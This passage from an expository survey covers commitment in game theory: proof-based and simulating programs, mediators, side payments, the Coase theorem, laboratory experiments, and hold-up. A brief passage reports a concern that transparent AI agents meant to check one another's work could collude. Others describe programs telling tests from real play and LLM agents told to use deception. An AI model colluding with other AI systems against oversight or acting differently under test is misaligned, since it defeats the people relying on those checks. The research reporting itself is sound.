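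They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots give. If S were provable, each would find a proof that the other gives and would therefore give, making S true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs find the proof and give. The same argument doesn't show that both withhold, because FairBot needs a proof to give but not to withhold.

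The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different axioms. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that they still cooperate when they have limited time and check only proofs up to some maximum length, as long as that maximum is large enough.

FairBot also gives to programs that would have given anyway, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot gives only if it can also prove that the other program would withhold from a program that always withholds. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that always give.

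A program's default action when it finds no proof can matter a great deal. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) pair a cautious program, which withholds unless it can prove that the other gives, with a trusting one, which gives unless it can prove that the other withholds. The trusting program always gives and gets nothing back. Swapping "give" and "withhold" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. Since the cautious program never gives to one that withholds, it must be the one that withholds. Duclaux and colleagues checked this argument by computer, along with the proof that two cautious programs cooperate.

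### Programs that simulate each other

Proofs are of little use against a program that nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network. A program could instead run the other's code and copy what it does, but two programs that both did this would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is to have the program give immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulate the other program and copy it. If that probability is 5%, it takes an average of 20 runs, counting the first, for one to give immediately. Each earlier run then copies the one it simulated, so both programs give.

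The immediate gift makes the program slightly exploitable. Someone who always withholds gets 5 in 5% of cases, or 0.25 on average, much less than the 3 they could get by giving. In the exchange, always withholding is better than giving only if the probability of an immediate gift is above 60%.

This method fails with three or more players, because each run would have to simulate at least two others and the number of simulations could explode. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines when the simulations stop. A program can't tell whether it is being simulated, so it can't behave well only in simulations. With shared randomness, such programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player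 to. Without shared randomness, simulation can't reproduce all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem.

All these methods depend on reading or running the program that will actually make the choice. Duclaux and colleagues suppose that players can always switch to a program that looks the same to their opponent but acts differently. They prove that equilibria without randomising then have only the outcomes they have in the original game, so Ana and Ben both withhold again. Testing a program on sample cases doesn't solve this if the program can tell the tests from the real exchange. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical to require agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

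More transparency isn't always good for everyone else, either. In the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, transparency increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they consider this a risk when AI agents are supposed to check one another's work, because the agents might collude. Shops can collude in a similar way by all promising to match any competitor's price. None can then win customers by cutting its own price, so they can all charge what a monopolist would.

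### Handing the choice to a mediator

Ana and Ben wouldn't need to read each other's code if they both trusted the same third party. In *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz study mediators who announce a plan in advance and act for anyone who chooses to delegate to them. In the exchange, the mediator could plan to give on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to withhold on behalf of a player who delegates alone. This yields the same payoffs as the table of conditional agents.

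Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly study agreements that hold even if several players leave together. Suppose there are three players, and giving costs a player 2 but provides 2.5 to each of the other two. If all three give, they get 3 each. Suppose a mediator gives on the players' behalf, but only if all three delegate to it. A player who leaves alone then gets 0, and two who leave together and give to each other get only 0.5 each, so leaving doesn't benefit them. But if the mediator kept giving for the other two after one player left, that player would get 5 by withholding.

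### Language models as programmers

Programs that read their opponents' code have had mixed success in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that a 2013 tournament gave each program its opponent's source code, but analysing this code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code.

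They also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The agents revised their programs over ten stages and could see the opponent's program from the previous stage. Some were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The second, cooperative group lost a few points to the other two.

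Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate which types would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that "belong" to the other player, the plain score-maximisers always won.

This is only weak evidence that models can use code to make conditional commitments. The programs played ten rounds of each game at every stage, so they could also reward or punish each other's earlier moves. They analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma they increasingly relied on simple reciprocity, which doesn't require reading the opponent's code.

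### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Françoise Forges (2013) extended the theorem of Kalai and colleagues to players with private information. Her players can't verify what others tell them, so an arrangement works only if nobody would gain by misrepresenting their information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) removes this restriction by letting players reveal verifiable information only to those who have made suitable commitments.

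One of their examples involves two countries disputing a territory worth 100. Each country would lose 10 by going to war, and the second country would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. The first country thinks the second is equally likely to be strong or weak, and makes a single offer. It does best to offer 20, which a weak country accepts. A strong country fights, because war is worth 60 to it on average. The first country gets 80 if the second is weak and expects 20 if it is strong, an average of 50.

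A strong country could invite inspectors to prove its strength, and the first country would then offer 60. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, which the first country would attack. The strong country is therefore better off keeping the inspectors out and going to war.

It could instead admit them only if the first country commits to leaving the weak point alone and to offering 65 to a strong country and 25 to a weak one. Either type of second country then gets 5 more than before, and the first country averages 55 instead of 50. This wouldn't work without verification, because a weak country would claim to be strong. To be certain of avoiding war, the first country would then have to offer both types at least 60, which would leave it with at most 40.

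If the inspectors could assess the country's strength without learning about the weak point, no conditions would be necessary. A strong country would invite them in, and the first country would infer that any country that refused was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may often be unable to reveal only some of their private information in this way, because showing another agent their code could also reveal how to exploit them.

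### A theorem that permits too much

Folk theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't predict that it will happen. In the exchange, Ana could get anything from 0 to 4.2 in equilibrium, and so could Ben. If she submits a plan that gives her 4 and he submits one that gives them 3 each, the plans don't match and both get 0. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the parties to agree on a contract by talking. That seems reasonable when one contract is clearly the best for both, but when each party prefers a different one, they still have to bargain.

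Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, asks whether a planner could set up the negotiations so that they always lead to a Pareto-efficient result. In each round, the players take turns announcing what they will commit to, and then vote. The commitments become binding if everyone votes yes. Otherwise, the players go on to the next round or, after the last round, play the game without commitments.

One round is enough in the version of the exchange where Ana moves first. If the vote fails, both get 0, so each will reject any deal that leaves them with −2. Mutual giving is the only outcome that both prefer to 0. Ana therefore commits to giving, Ben commits to giving if she does, and both vote yes.

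Longer games may need more rounds. Players can always vote no and continue with one round fewer, so an extra round never makes anyone worse off. Xiong shows that if the result with fewer rounds was inefficient, an extra round makes everyone strictly better off. These improvements can't continue forever, because the number of possible outcomes is finite. So with enough rounds, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is.

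By contrast, Itai Arieli, Yakov Babichenko and Tennenholtz proposed a class of protocols in 2017 that can guarantee efficiency for two players but not for four or more. Xiong's result leaves open how the players divide the gains, and who gets more may depend on the order in which they speak. Someone also has to impose the procedure. Xiong's strongest result for games with simultaneous moves requires a severe penalty for everyone if the negotiations fail, so players are no longer free to remain uncommitted.

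Safe Pareto improvements don't require the players to choose an equilibrium. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes one kind that relies on players credibly revealing how they would have played by default, so that their commitments can depend on it.

### Conditional contributions in the laboratory

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested how people use conditional commitments in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). Their 44 subjects played in groups of four, and each subject had 20 tokens. Every token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 to each member, so contributors lost a net 0.6 per token. Subjects chose a fixed contribution and also filled in a table with what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. One member, drawn at random, then contributed according to the table, while the other three made their fixed contributions.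 This avoided circularity because only one person's contribution depended on anyone else's.

About half of the subjects contributed more when the others did, even though this lowered their own earnings. About 30% contributed nothing, no matter what the others did. Many people are therefore willing to contribute if others do, but a group can't count on everyone to do so.

Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler studied a mechanism that lets everyone make their contribution conditional. Members send messages of the form "I will contribute if at least *k* of us do", and the mechanism chooses the largest group of contributors whose conditions are all met. For example, if two people each say they will contribute if both do, the mechanism chooses both.

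Suppose there are five people, contributing costs 2, and every contribution is worth 1 to each of the five. Each person commits to contribute only if at least *k* people contribute in total. Three contributors are enough for each of them to gain, so setting *k* at 3 is safe. If all five contribute, they get 3 each. But if everyone sets *k* at 3, a person who refuses gets 4, because the other four still contribute. If everyone sets *k* at 5, a single refusal stops all contributions, so the person who refuses gets 0. Requiring all five to contribute therefore removes the temptation to free-ride, but it also lets one stubborn or confused member ruin the project for everyone.

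Reischmann and Oechssler argue that groups can learn to set suitable conditions over repeated rounds. In their model, people switch to messages that would serve them better, but avoid any that could leave them worse off than if nobody had contributed. Play eventually settles on efficient outcomes. In their laboratory experiments, groups using the mechanism contributed more than groups whose members could only contribute unconditionally.

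## Contracts that pay others to cooperate

Ana can also get Ben's pump by paying for it. If she signs a contract to pay him a little more than 2 for the pump, he does better by handing it over, whatever she does with her motor. She profits too, because the pump is worth 5 to her. A transfer like this between players, which depends on the actions they play, is called a side payment. The contract needs someone to verify that he delivered and to enforce it.

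### Bargaining toward an efficient outcome

Ronald Coase explored bargains of this kind in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose the rancher gains 3 by letting them stray, and they do 5 worth of damage to the crops. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he keeps them in, because he would owe 5. If the law lets them stray, the farmer can offer him 4 to keep them in, which leaves each of them better off by 1. The cattle stay in under either law, though the law affects who pays.

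George Stigler named this idea the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five conditions for it: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties. Their experiment suggests that perfect property rights matter little for efficiency. Economists disagree about how far the theorem applies to real problems. Medema (2020) reports that some would make it the default for analysing policy, while one critic confined it to a "transactions costs-free fairyland".

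In Coase's example, only the rancher's choice harms anyone. In a social dilemma, each party's choice affects the other, so both may want to offer payments. Suppose Ana and Ben can each spend 5 to add a unit to something they both use. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

| | Ben contributes | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Ana doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

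This is a prisoner's dilemma. But now suppose that each offers to pay the other 2 for contributing.

| | Ben contributes | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana contributes | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Ana doesn't | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both contribute, the payments cancel out. Whatever the other does, contributing is now at least as good as not contributing, so mutual contribution is an equilibrium. In 1978 Joel Guttman proposed a similar scheme in which people offer to match one another's contributions at some rate. Hal Varian's "compensation mechanism" (1994) applies the idea more widely. Each player announces what they will pay the other for cooperating, and they play the game after both have seen the offers. Employers who match their staff's gifts to charity do something similar.

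### Offers that undo other offers

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked whether Ana and Ben would make those offers. Suppose Ben has offered Ana 2 for contributing. Instead of offering him the same, she promises to pay him 1.1 for each contribution either of them makes.

| | Ben contributes | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Ana doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

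Ana no longer wants to contribute, because she would have to hand back more than half of Ben's reward. Ben can see this, but he still contributes, because Ana's payment of 1.1 more than covers the 1 he loses by contributing alone. Ana ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players can promise any payment for any combination of actions. Everyone sees the promises and knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing to write, and a court enforces them perfectly. The outcome can still be inefficient, because each player uses payments to get the outcome that is best for themselves. Guttman's and Varian's schemes avoid this result by restricting what people can offer.

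Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo payoff" as the most that player could secure if nobody else could promise anything. If the promises leave more than one equilibrium, the worst one for that player counts. Ana's solo payoff here is 3, because she would pay Ben just over 1 to contribute, contribute nothing herself, and keep almost 3. Ben's is also 3.

They proved that in a two-player game, definite promises can lead to an outcome in equilibrium only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. If Ana were getting less, she could cancel Ben's promises by promising the same payments back to him, and then add the scheme she would have used alone. In the contribution game, the solo payoffs add to 6, but mutual contribution yields only 4 in total. The game's only equilibria are inefficient, and in them the players choose their promises at random.

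Side payments can even destroy an existing efficient equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben each pick one of three projects, and earn nothing unless they pick the same one. The first project pays each of them 2, the second pays 3 to Ana alone, and the third pays 3 to Ben alone. Without side payments, they can both pick the first project, and neither would want to change. Once they can offer side payments, each has a solo payoff of 3, and no project can give them both that much.

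This problem does not arise in the exchange of motor and pump. Ana could get almost 3 by paying Ben just over 2 for the pump and keeping her motor, and Ben could do the same to her. But these solo payoffs add up to no more than the 6 they get if both give, so mutual offers of 2 are an equilibrium. Each gift in the exchange raises the total by 3, whereas in the contribution game the first contribution raises it by 3 and the second by only 1. Each person in the contribution game therefore has more to gain from getting the other to contribute alone.

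Jackson and Wilkie confirm Coase's conclusion for cases like the rancher's, where only one party's choice affects the other. Two firms that compete on price can also use side payments to sustain the monopoly price, which is efficient for them but bad for their customers. Firms that compete by choosing quantities can't, at least in a standard case with two firms and no production costs. Each firm could get at least 80% of the monopoly profit on its own, and no division of that profit would give both that much.

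### Three or more players

Suppose Carla joins the contribution game, and Ana promises to pay each of the others a huge sum if she fails to contribute. If Ben were the only other player, he could cancel her promise by promising the same sum back. With Carla there too, he would have to repay Ana both his sum and Carla's, though he received only his own. Ana can therefore bind herself in a way that no single player can afford to undo.

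Because of this, Jackson and Wilkie's results are much more favourable for three or more players. Players can support any definite combination of actions that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. But every original equilibrium also survives, so a symmetric contribution game can still end with nobody contributing, as well as with everyone contributing.

The third player doesn't need a stake in the game. Ana and Ben could each leave a deposit with an outsider and lose it if they don't contribute. This has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, where the seller could negotiate with the person who held the bet. Jackson and Wilkie assume that players change their promises one at a time. If two of the three can revise theirs together, they can cancel the third player's promise, and in many games the outcome is again inefficient.

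### Accepting, refusing and staying out

So far, offers have taken effect without the recipient's agreement. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada 2003) also lets players bind themselves to rules for accepting payments. If the rules can depend only on what the players do in the game, mutual contribution still fails. To keep Ana from free-riding, Ben must have agreed to take her money when he contributes and she doesn't. She can exploit this by offering him 1.5 in that case and refusing any payment from him. He then contributes alone, and she gets 2.5 instead of 2.

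The result changes if acceptance can depend on the offers. Ben can then bind himself to accept only the offer that he and Ana have settled on. If she changes it, he refuses, and they go back to contributing nothing. With two players, this can support an outcome with the highest total payoff, as long as each player gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises. With more players, Yamada also makes the payments depend on whether everyone has accepted. That version works even if players can't promise to pay more than they earn in the game, provided everyone's final payoff is at least 0. By contrast, Jackson and Wilkie's model lets players threaten themselves with debts too large for any real person to pay.

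Saijo, Masuda and colleagues (2016), in *Approval mechanism to solve prisoner's dilemma*, use no payments. After both players have chosen, each can approve or reject the other's choice. If either rejects, both get what they would have got from mutual defection. In theory this produces cooperation if players work backward and discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but subgame perfection alone doesn't guarantee it. Under Varian's mechanism, subgame perfection guarantees cooperation, but discarding strategies in this way does not.

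Jackson and Wilkie suggest two other remedies. One is a contract that forbids the parties to make further contracts with each other. The other is to agree first to share the total equally, regardless of who contributes. In the contribution game, Ana and Ben would then get 2 each if both contributed, 1.5 each if one did and nothing if neither did. Both would want to contribute, and neither could gain by influencing the other's choice. But they still have to agree on that contract, and each knows what they could get by making their own offers instead.

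The order of offers seems to matter less. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns wouldn't help much as long as everyone can respond to everyone else's promises, because solo payoffs would still set the minimum that players accept. But *Alternate contracts for side payments*, which examines which efficient equilibria survive when two players take turns making binding offers, does find some advantage over simultaneous offers. Another option is to let only one party propose a contract, as in some work on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

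In larger groups, people may prefer not to negotiate. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, model contract negotiations both when players must take part and when they can opt out. With two players, every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency requirement is efficient in both cases. With more than two players who can opt out, all such equilibria are inefficient in some situations, because some people stay out and benefit from what the others agree to do.

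Suppose five neighbours can each contribute to a project. Each contribution costs the contributor 2.5 and is worth 1 to each of the five. Those who come to a meeting sign a contract to contribute if this benefits them as a group, and the others contribute nothing.

| People at the meeting | Payoff to each person there | Payoff to each person at home |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | – |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
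| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 or fewer | 0 | 0 |

If all five plan to attend, any one of them would rather stay home and get 4, and if four plan to attend, any one of those four would rather stay home and get 3. Attendance is stable at three, because if one more person left, nobody would contribute. With three attending, the group's total payoff is 7.5, instead of the 12.5 they would get if all five attended.

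Requiring all five to sign would remove the temptation to stay home, as in Reischmann and Oechssler's mechanism, but once someone has stayed home, the other four would rather go ahead without them. Ellingsen and Paltseva instead propose taking some actions out of individuals' control. If one member's use of an asset affects the others, it may be better for the group to own the asset collectively.

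### Small pledges in stages

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) keeps individual offers but limits their size. Its main example has two players who each choose A or B.

| | Ben plays A | Ben plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Ana plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Ben always does better with A, so both play A and get 0. If both played B, their payoffs would total 7, and Ana could share enough to make both of them better off. With unlimited promises, she could exploit Ben instead. She could commit herself to B by promising to pay him 10 if she played A. If she also offered him 1.1 if both played B, his best reply would be B, leaving him with −1.9 and her with 8.9.

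One safeguard would be a vote after the promises, in which any player could void all of them. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it lets people cancel one another's binding contracts. In their protocol, the players make public, binding pledges of payment over many rounds, with a fixed cap on how much each player can pledge for any outcome in a single round. After each round the players vote, and another round takes place only if everyone agrees. Otherwise they play the game with all the pledges made so far.

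Suppose the cap is 1, and the plan is for Ana to get 4 and Ben 3. In each of six rounds, Ana pledges Ben another 1 if both play B. The payoffs in the other three outcomes stay the same.

| Rounds completed | Ana's payoff if both play B | Ben's payoff if both play B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

After the sixth round, they stop and both play B. If either departs from the plan earlier, they stop at once and both play A. Neither can escape this punishment by making an unplanned pledge, because someone who switches from A while the other plays A loses 2, and nobody can change a payoff by more than 1 before the other stops the process. Ana might like to stop after three rounds and collect 7, but they would then both play A and she would get 0.

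This threat is less convincing later on. If Ana stops after four rounds and both then play B, she gets 6 and Ben gets 1, and neither would want to switch to A alone. Both would be better off than under the planned punishment. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude threats that both players would rather abandon together. If Ana expects Ben to be willing to drop the punishment, she has a reason to stop early.

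Geffner and colleagues prove a general version of the result for almost any equilibrium of any finite game. If the highest possible total payoff can be divided so that every player gets strictly more than in that equilibrium, then for some cap the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly that division. In the contribution game, for example, both players can now contribute and get 2 each.

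The theorem excludes equilibria that a tiny payment could destroy. In one of the paper's examples, both players get 5 in equilibrium and could both get 6, but the first player would lose nothing by switching to another action. By promising to pay a tiny amount if she plays her original action, she can ensure that she gets at least 9 and the second player gets only 2.

Players who can't pay each other and can only pledge to destroy their own money can still reach any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to an equilibrium. In the exchange, Ana and Ben could each pledge, in each of four rounds, to destroy another 0.5 if they received a part and kept their own. After four rounds, each player's pledges add up to 2, which is all they would gain by doing so. If both give their parts, nobody destroys anything.

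Like the folk theorems, these results show that good equilibria exist, but not that players will reach them. In the A-or-B game, Ana and Ben could plan for her to get 6 and him 1, or the reverse, and each has a reason to hold out for a better division. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split, and note that their proofs specify which pledges to make. They also argue that bad equilibria of the protocol can't be much worse than those of the original game, because anyone can stop after the first round, but they acknowledge that none of this guarantees a good outcome. The protocol can also take a great many rounds if the cap is small.

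The protocol resembles disarmament games, which Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer studied in 2017 and 2018. Players in these games take turns giving up some of their options instead of pledging money. A player who gives up too much at once becomes vulnerable, but Deng and Conitzer showed that players can reach good outcomes in small steps. In the exchange, even one step can be too large, because Ben would keep the pump if Ana ruled out withholding. Money is easier to divide than options, so she can remove the temptation a little at a time.

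Disarmament, on the other hand, doesn't require anyone to pay, and others can check afterward whether a player used a forbidden option. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* uses disarmament as a source of safe Pareto improvements, but shows that deciding whether a particular act of disarmament qualifies is at least as hard as deciding whether two games are the same apart from the names of their actions.

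### Side payments in the laboratory

In early experiments on the Coase theorem, as in the rancher's case, one person controlled a choice that affected another. People generally reached efficient bargains. But in 1990, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that subjects traded consumption goods much less than the theorem predicts, apparently because people value things more once they own them.

James Andreoni and Hal Varian (1999) tested the compensation mechanism, which lets players offer to pay each other for cooperating, in a prisoner's dilemma. The two players earned 6 and 7 if both cooperated, and 3 and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 9 or 11, depending on their role, and the cooperator earned nothing. If the first player offers 5 for the other's cooperation and the second offers 4, cooperating is best for each whatever the other does. Allowing these offers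 raised the cooperation rate from 26% to 50%.

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, gave players a harder task. They ran three sessions for each of three prisoner's dilemma games, with 16 participants per session. In two of the sessions for each game, players first made binding offers to pay each other for cooperating, saw both offers, and then chose whether to cooperate. In the third, they played without offers. Each session had 25 rounds, with new partners drawn at random from a group of four.

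In the first game, a lone defector got 52 or 60 cents and a lone cooperator got 8. If the first player offers 12 cents for the other's cooperation and the second offers 16, mutual cooperation pays 44 and 48, while a player who defects alone gets only 40 or 44. But mutual defection still pays 28 and 24, and a player who cooperates alone gets less than that. The offers turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, so the players still have to trust each other to cooperate.

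| Game | Payoffs if both cooperate | Payoffs if both defect | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 6, 7 | 3, 4 | 26% | 50% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1 | 40, 52 | 28, 24 | 16% | 54% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 2 | 32, 52 | 20, 24 | 18% | 68% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 3 | 44, 36 | 32, 28 | 11% | 43% |

Cooperation rose roughly fourfold in the last three games. About 68% of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation was more common when both players strictly preferred to cooperate with a cooperator than when an offer left one of them indifferent. It was also more common when the two offers were equal. In the first game, 17 pairs had equal offers that were in the theoretically predicted range and left neither player indifferent, and 94% of them ended in mutual cooperation.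 People were more likely to cooperate if they had been offered more, but the amount they had promised to pay made no detectable difference.

Charness and colleagues recruited mostly graduate students or undergraduates with very high grades, because they wanted people likely to make theoretically sound offers. Other groups might do less well.

Neither experiment tests Jackson and Wilkie's counterexample. Players could pay only for the other person's cooperation, so nobody could make an offer like Ana's of 1.1 for every contribution. Even if players had been free to promise anything, Jackson and Wilkie's argument wouldn't have ruled out cooperation, because in all four games the solo payoffs add up to no more than mutual cooperation yields. The results show that people can use simple offers well, but they don't show how people would behave if they could also use offers to manipulate each other.

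Tests in other settings gave mixed results. In *Does the Varian Mechanism Work?*, Hamaguchi, Mitani and Saijo (2003) applied the compensation mechanism to emissions trading and found that it didn't work as the theory predicts. The size of the mechanism's penalties strongly affected what people did. Bracht (2010) studied a trust game in which only one player could offer to pay the other for cooperating. When an efficient outcome was possible, pairs reached it about two-thirds of the time. Some failures seem to have come from concerns about fairness and from payments weakening people's own willingness to cooperate.

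## What contracts leave out: hold-up, hidden effort and renegotiation

The side payments described so far depended on a court that could see what each player had done and would enforce the original terms. Often a court can't check everything that matters, and the parties may later prefer to rewrite the contract.

### Paying first and bargaining later

Suppose Ana can spend 4 adapting a motor to Ben's machine. The adapted motor is worth 6 to Ben and nothing to anyone else, and an ordinary motor is no use to him. Adapting it would create a surplus of 2. But if they settle the price only once the motor is ready, Ana has already spent the 4 and can't recover it by refusing to sell. They therefore bargain over the full 6, and if they split it equally, she gets 3. That would leave her 1 worse off than doing nothing, so she doesn't adapt the motor, and they both miss out on the surplus.

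This is hold-up, which arises because the motor is useful only to Ben. If Ana could sell it elsewhere for 3, they would bargain over only the remaining 3, and she would get 4.5. Any outside price above 2 would make the work worthwhile. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) call such investments relationship-specific because they raise the value of trade between two partners but are worth much less outside the relationship.

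If Ana and Ben agreed on a price of 5 in advance, each would gain 1. But a court could enforce this agreement only if it could tell an adapted motor from an ordinary one. If it can't, Ana can deliver an ordinary motor and demand the 5. The contract is incomplete because it doesn't distinguish circumstances in which different acts would be best.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that hold-up gives firms a reason to merge instead of trading with each other. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman asked in 1983 why one firm would ever buy another rather than sign a contract with it. According to Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), earlier work by Oliver Williamson had been less clear about the costs of merging than about the benefits. Grossman and Hart's 1986 paper explained both the costs and the benefits.

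If Ana buys Ben's machine, she no longer has to bargain with him, so she spends 4 on the motor and keeps the 6. But suppose Ben could spend 1 on an improvement that adds 4 to the machine's earnings, and a court can't verify this either. He would make the improvement if he owned the machine. Once Ana owns it, the 4 would go to her, so he doesn't make it. The sale gains them 2 and loses them 3, so they do better to stay separate. If the improvement added only 2, the sale would be worthwhile. Ownership matters in this theory because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990 to many people and assets. One of their conclusions is that assets useful only together should have a single owner, since separate owners could hold each other up.

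### Hidden effort in a team

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) deals with a different gap in contracts. Team members may see what they produced together but not how hard each person worked.

Suppose each hour that Ana or Ben works adds 8 to their joint output, and the effort of working *h* hours is as bad for a person as losing *h*² of output. The total surplus is highest if each works four hours. They then produce 64, and their effort offsets 32 of it, which leaves 32. But if they split the output equally, each gets only 4 for an extra hour and stops after two. They then produce 32, and their effort offsets 8 of it, which leaves 24.

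Dividing the output differently won't solve this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof that no rule works if the members always share exactly what they produce. Suppose some rule did make four hours each an equilibrium. If Ana works three hours instead, she saves 7 in effort (16 − 9) and output falls from 64 to 56. To deter her, the rule must pay her at least 7 less when output is 56. Ben must be deterred too, and output is 56 whichever of them slacks, so the rule must also pay him at least 7 less. Their combined pay would then have to fall by at least 14, but it can fall only by 8, the drop in output. The same contradiction appears for any cut of *d* hours where *d* is less than four, since 2(8*d* − *d*²) is then greater than 8*d*. Fines between the two members don't help, because whatever one pays the other receives.

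An outsider can take the money withheld from the team when output falls short. Suppose Carla agrees to pay Ana and Ben 30 each if output reaches 64, and otherwise keeps everything. If Ben works four hours, Ana gets 14, after subtracting the cost of her effort, by also working four hours, and at most 0 by working less. Four hours each is therefore an equilibrium. Ana and Ben get 14 each, up from 12, and Carla earns 4.

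Both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because either of them would have to work eight hours, at a cost of 64, to reach the target alone. Carla also does very well if the team just misses the target. She could secretly pay Ana 31 to stop slightly short, keep an output of 63, and be left with 32 instead of 4. The members could do without Carla by agreeing to destroy the output if they miss the target, but once they had missed it, both would want to cancel the agreement.

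The outsider is often whoever commissioned the work. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) studies projects with many agents who may free-ride on one another, and looks for payments that nearly maximise total welfare and that a computer can find quickly.

### When the parties can reopen the contract

Economists disagree about how much of the hold-up problem a better contract could solve. William Rogerson argued in *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (1992) that contracts can produce efficient investment in a wide range of cases, even when the parties have private information. His argument requires that the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate, and that each investment directly affects only the investor's own costs or benefits.

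Simple contracts can work well for investments of that kind. Suppose Ana supplies a buyer who needs only an ordinary motor, and she can spend 4 on a tool that cuts her production cost by 6. If they have fixed the price in advance, she keeps the whole saving and buys the tool; otherwise, the buyer will bargain for part of the saving. Edlin and Reichelstein identified conditions under which fixed prices and the ordinary legal remedies for breach are enough to produce efficient investment.

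Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, found very different results for "cooperative" investments, which directly benefit the other party, as Ana's adapted motor does. An option contract that gives Ben the right, but not the duty, to buy the motor for 5 looks promising. He would buy an adapted motor, because it is worth 6 to him, and refuse an ordinary one, so Ana has a reason to adapt it. The court needs to know only whether Ben bought the motor.

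But suppose Ben lets the option lapse and then offers to bargain. Ana has an adapted motor that nobody else wants, and they settle on 3 as before. Ben gains 3 this way, compared with 1 if he uses the option. Ana foresees this and doesn't adapt the motor. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, summarises the general result that contracts have no value if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't commit themselves not to renegotiate. He then shows that contracts generally do have value in a modified version of the model.

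The timing of renegotiation also matters. Under many proposed contracts, the parties report what they know before they trade. Göller (2019) cites Joel Watson's finding that renegotiation restricts such contracts more if it can happen after the reports than if it can happen only before them. Göller adds that if it can happen only before the reports, the parties can often still achieve the best possible outcome.

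### Contracts about payoffs

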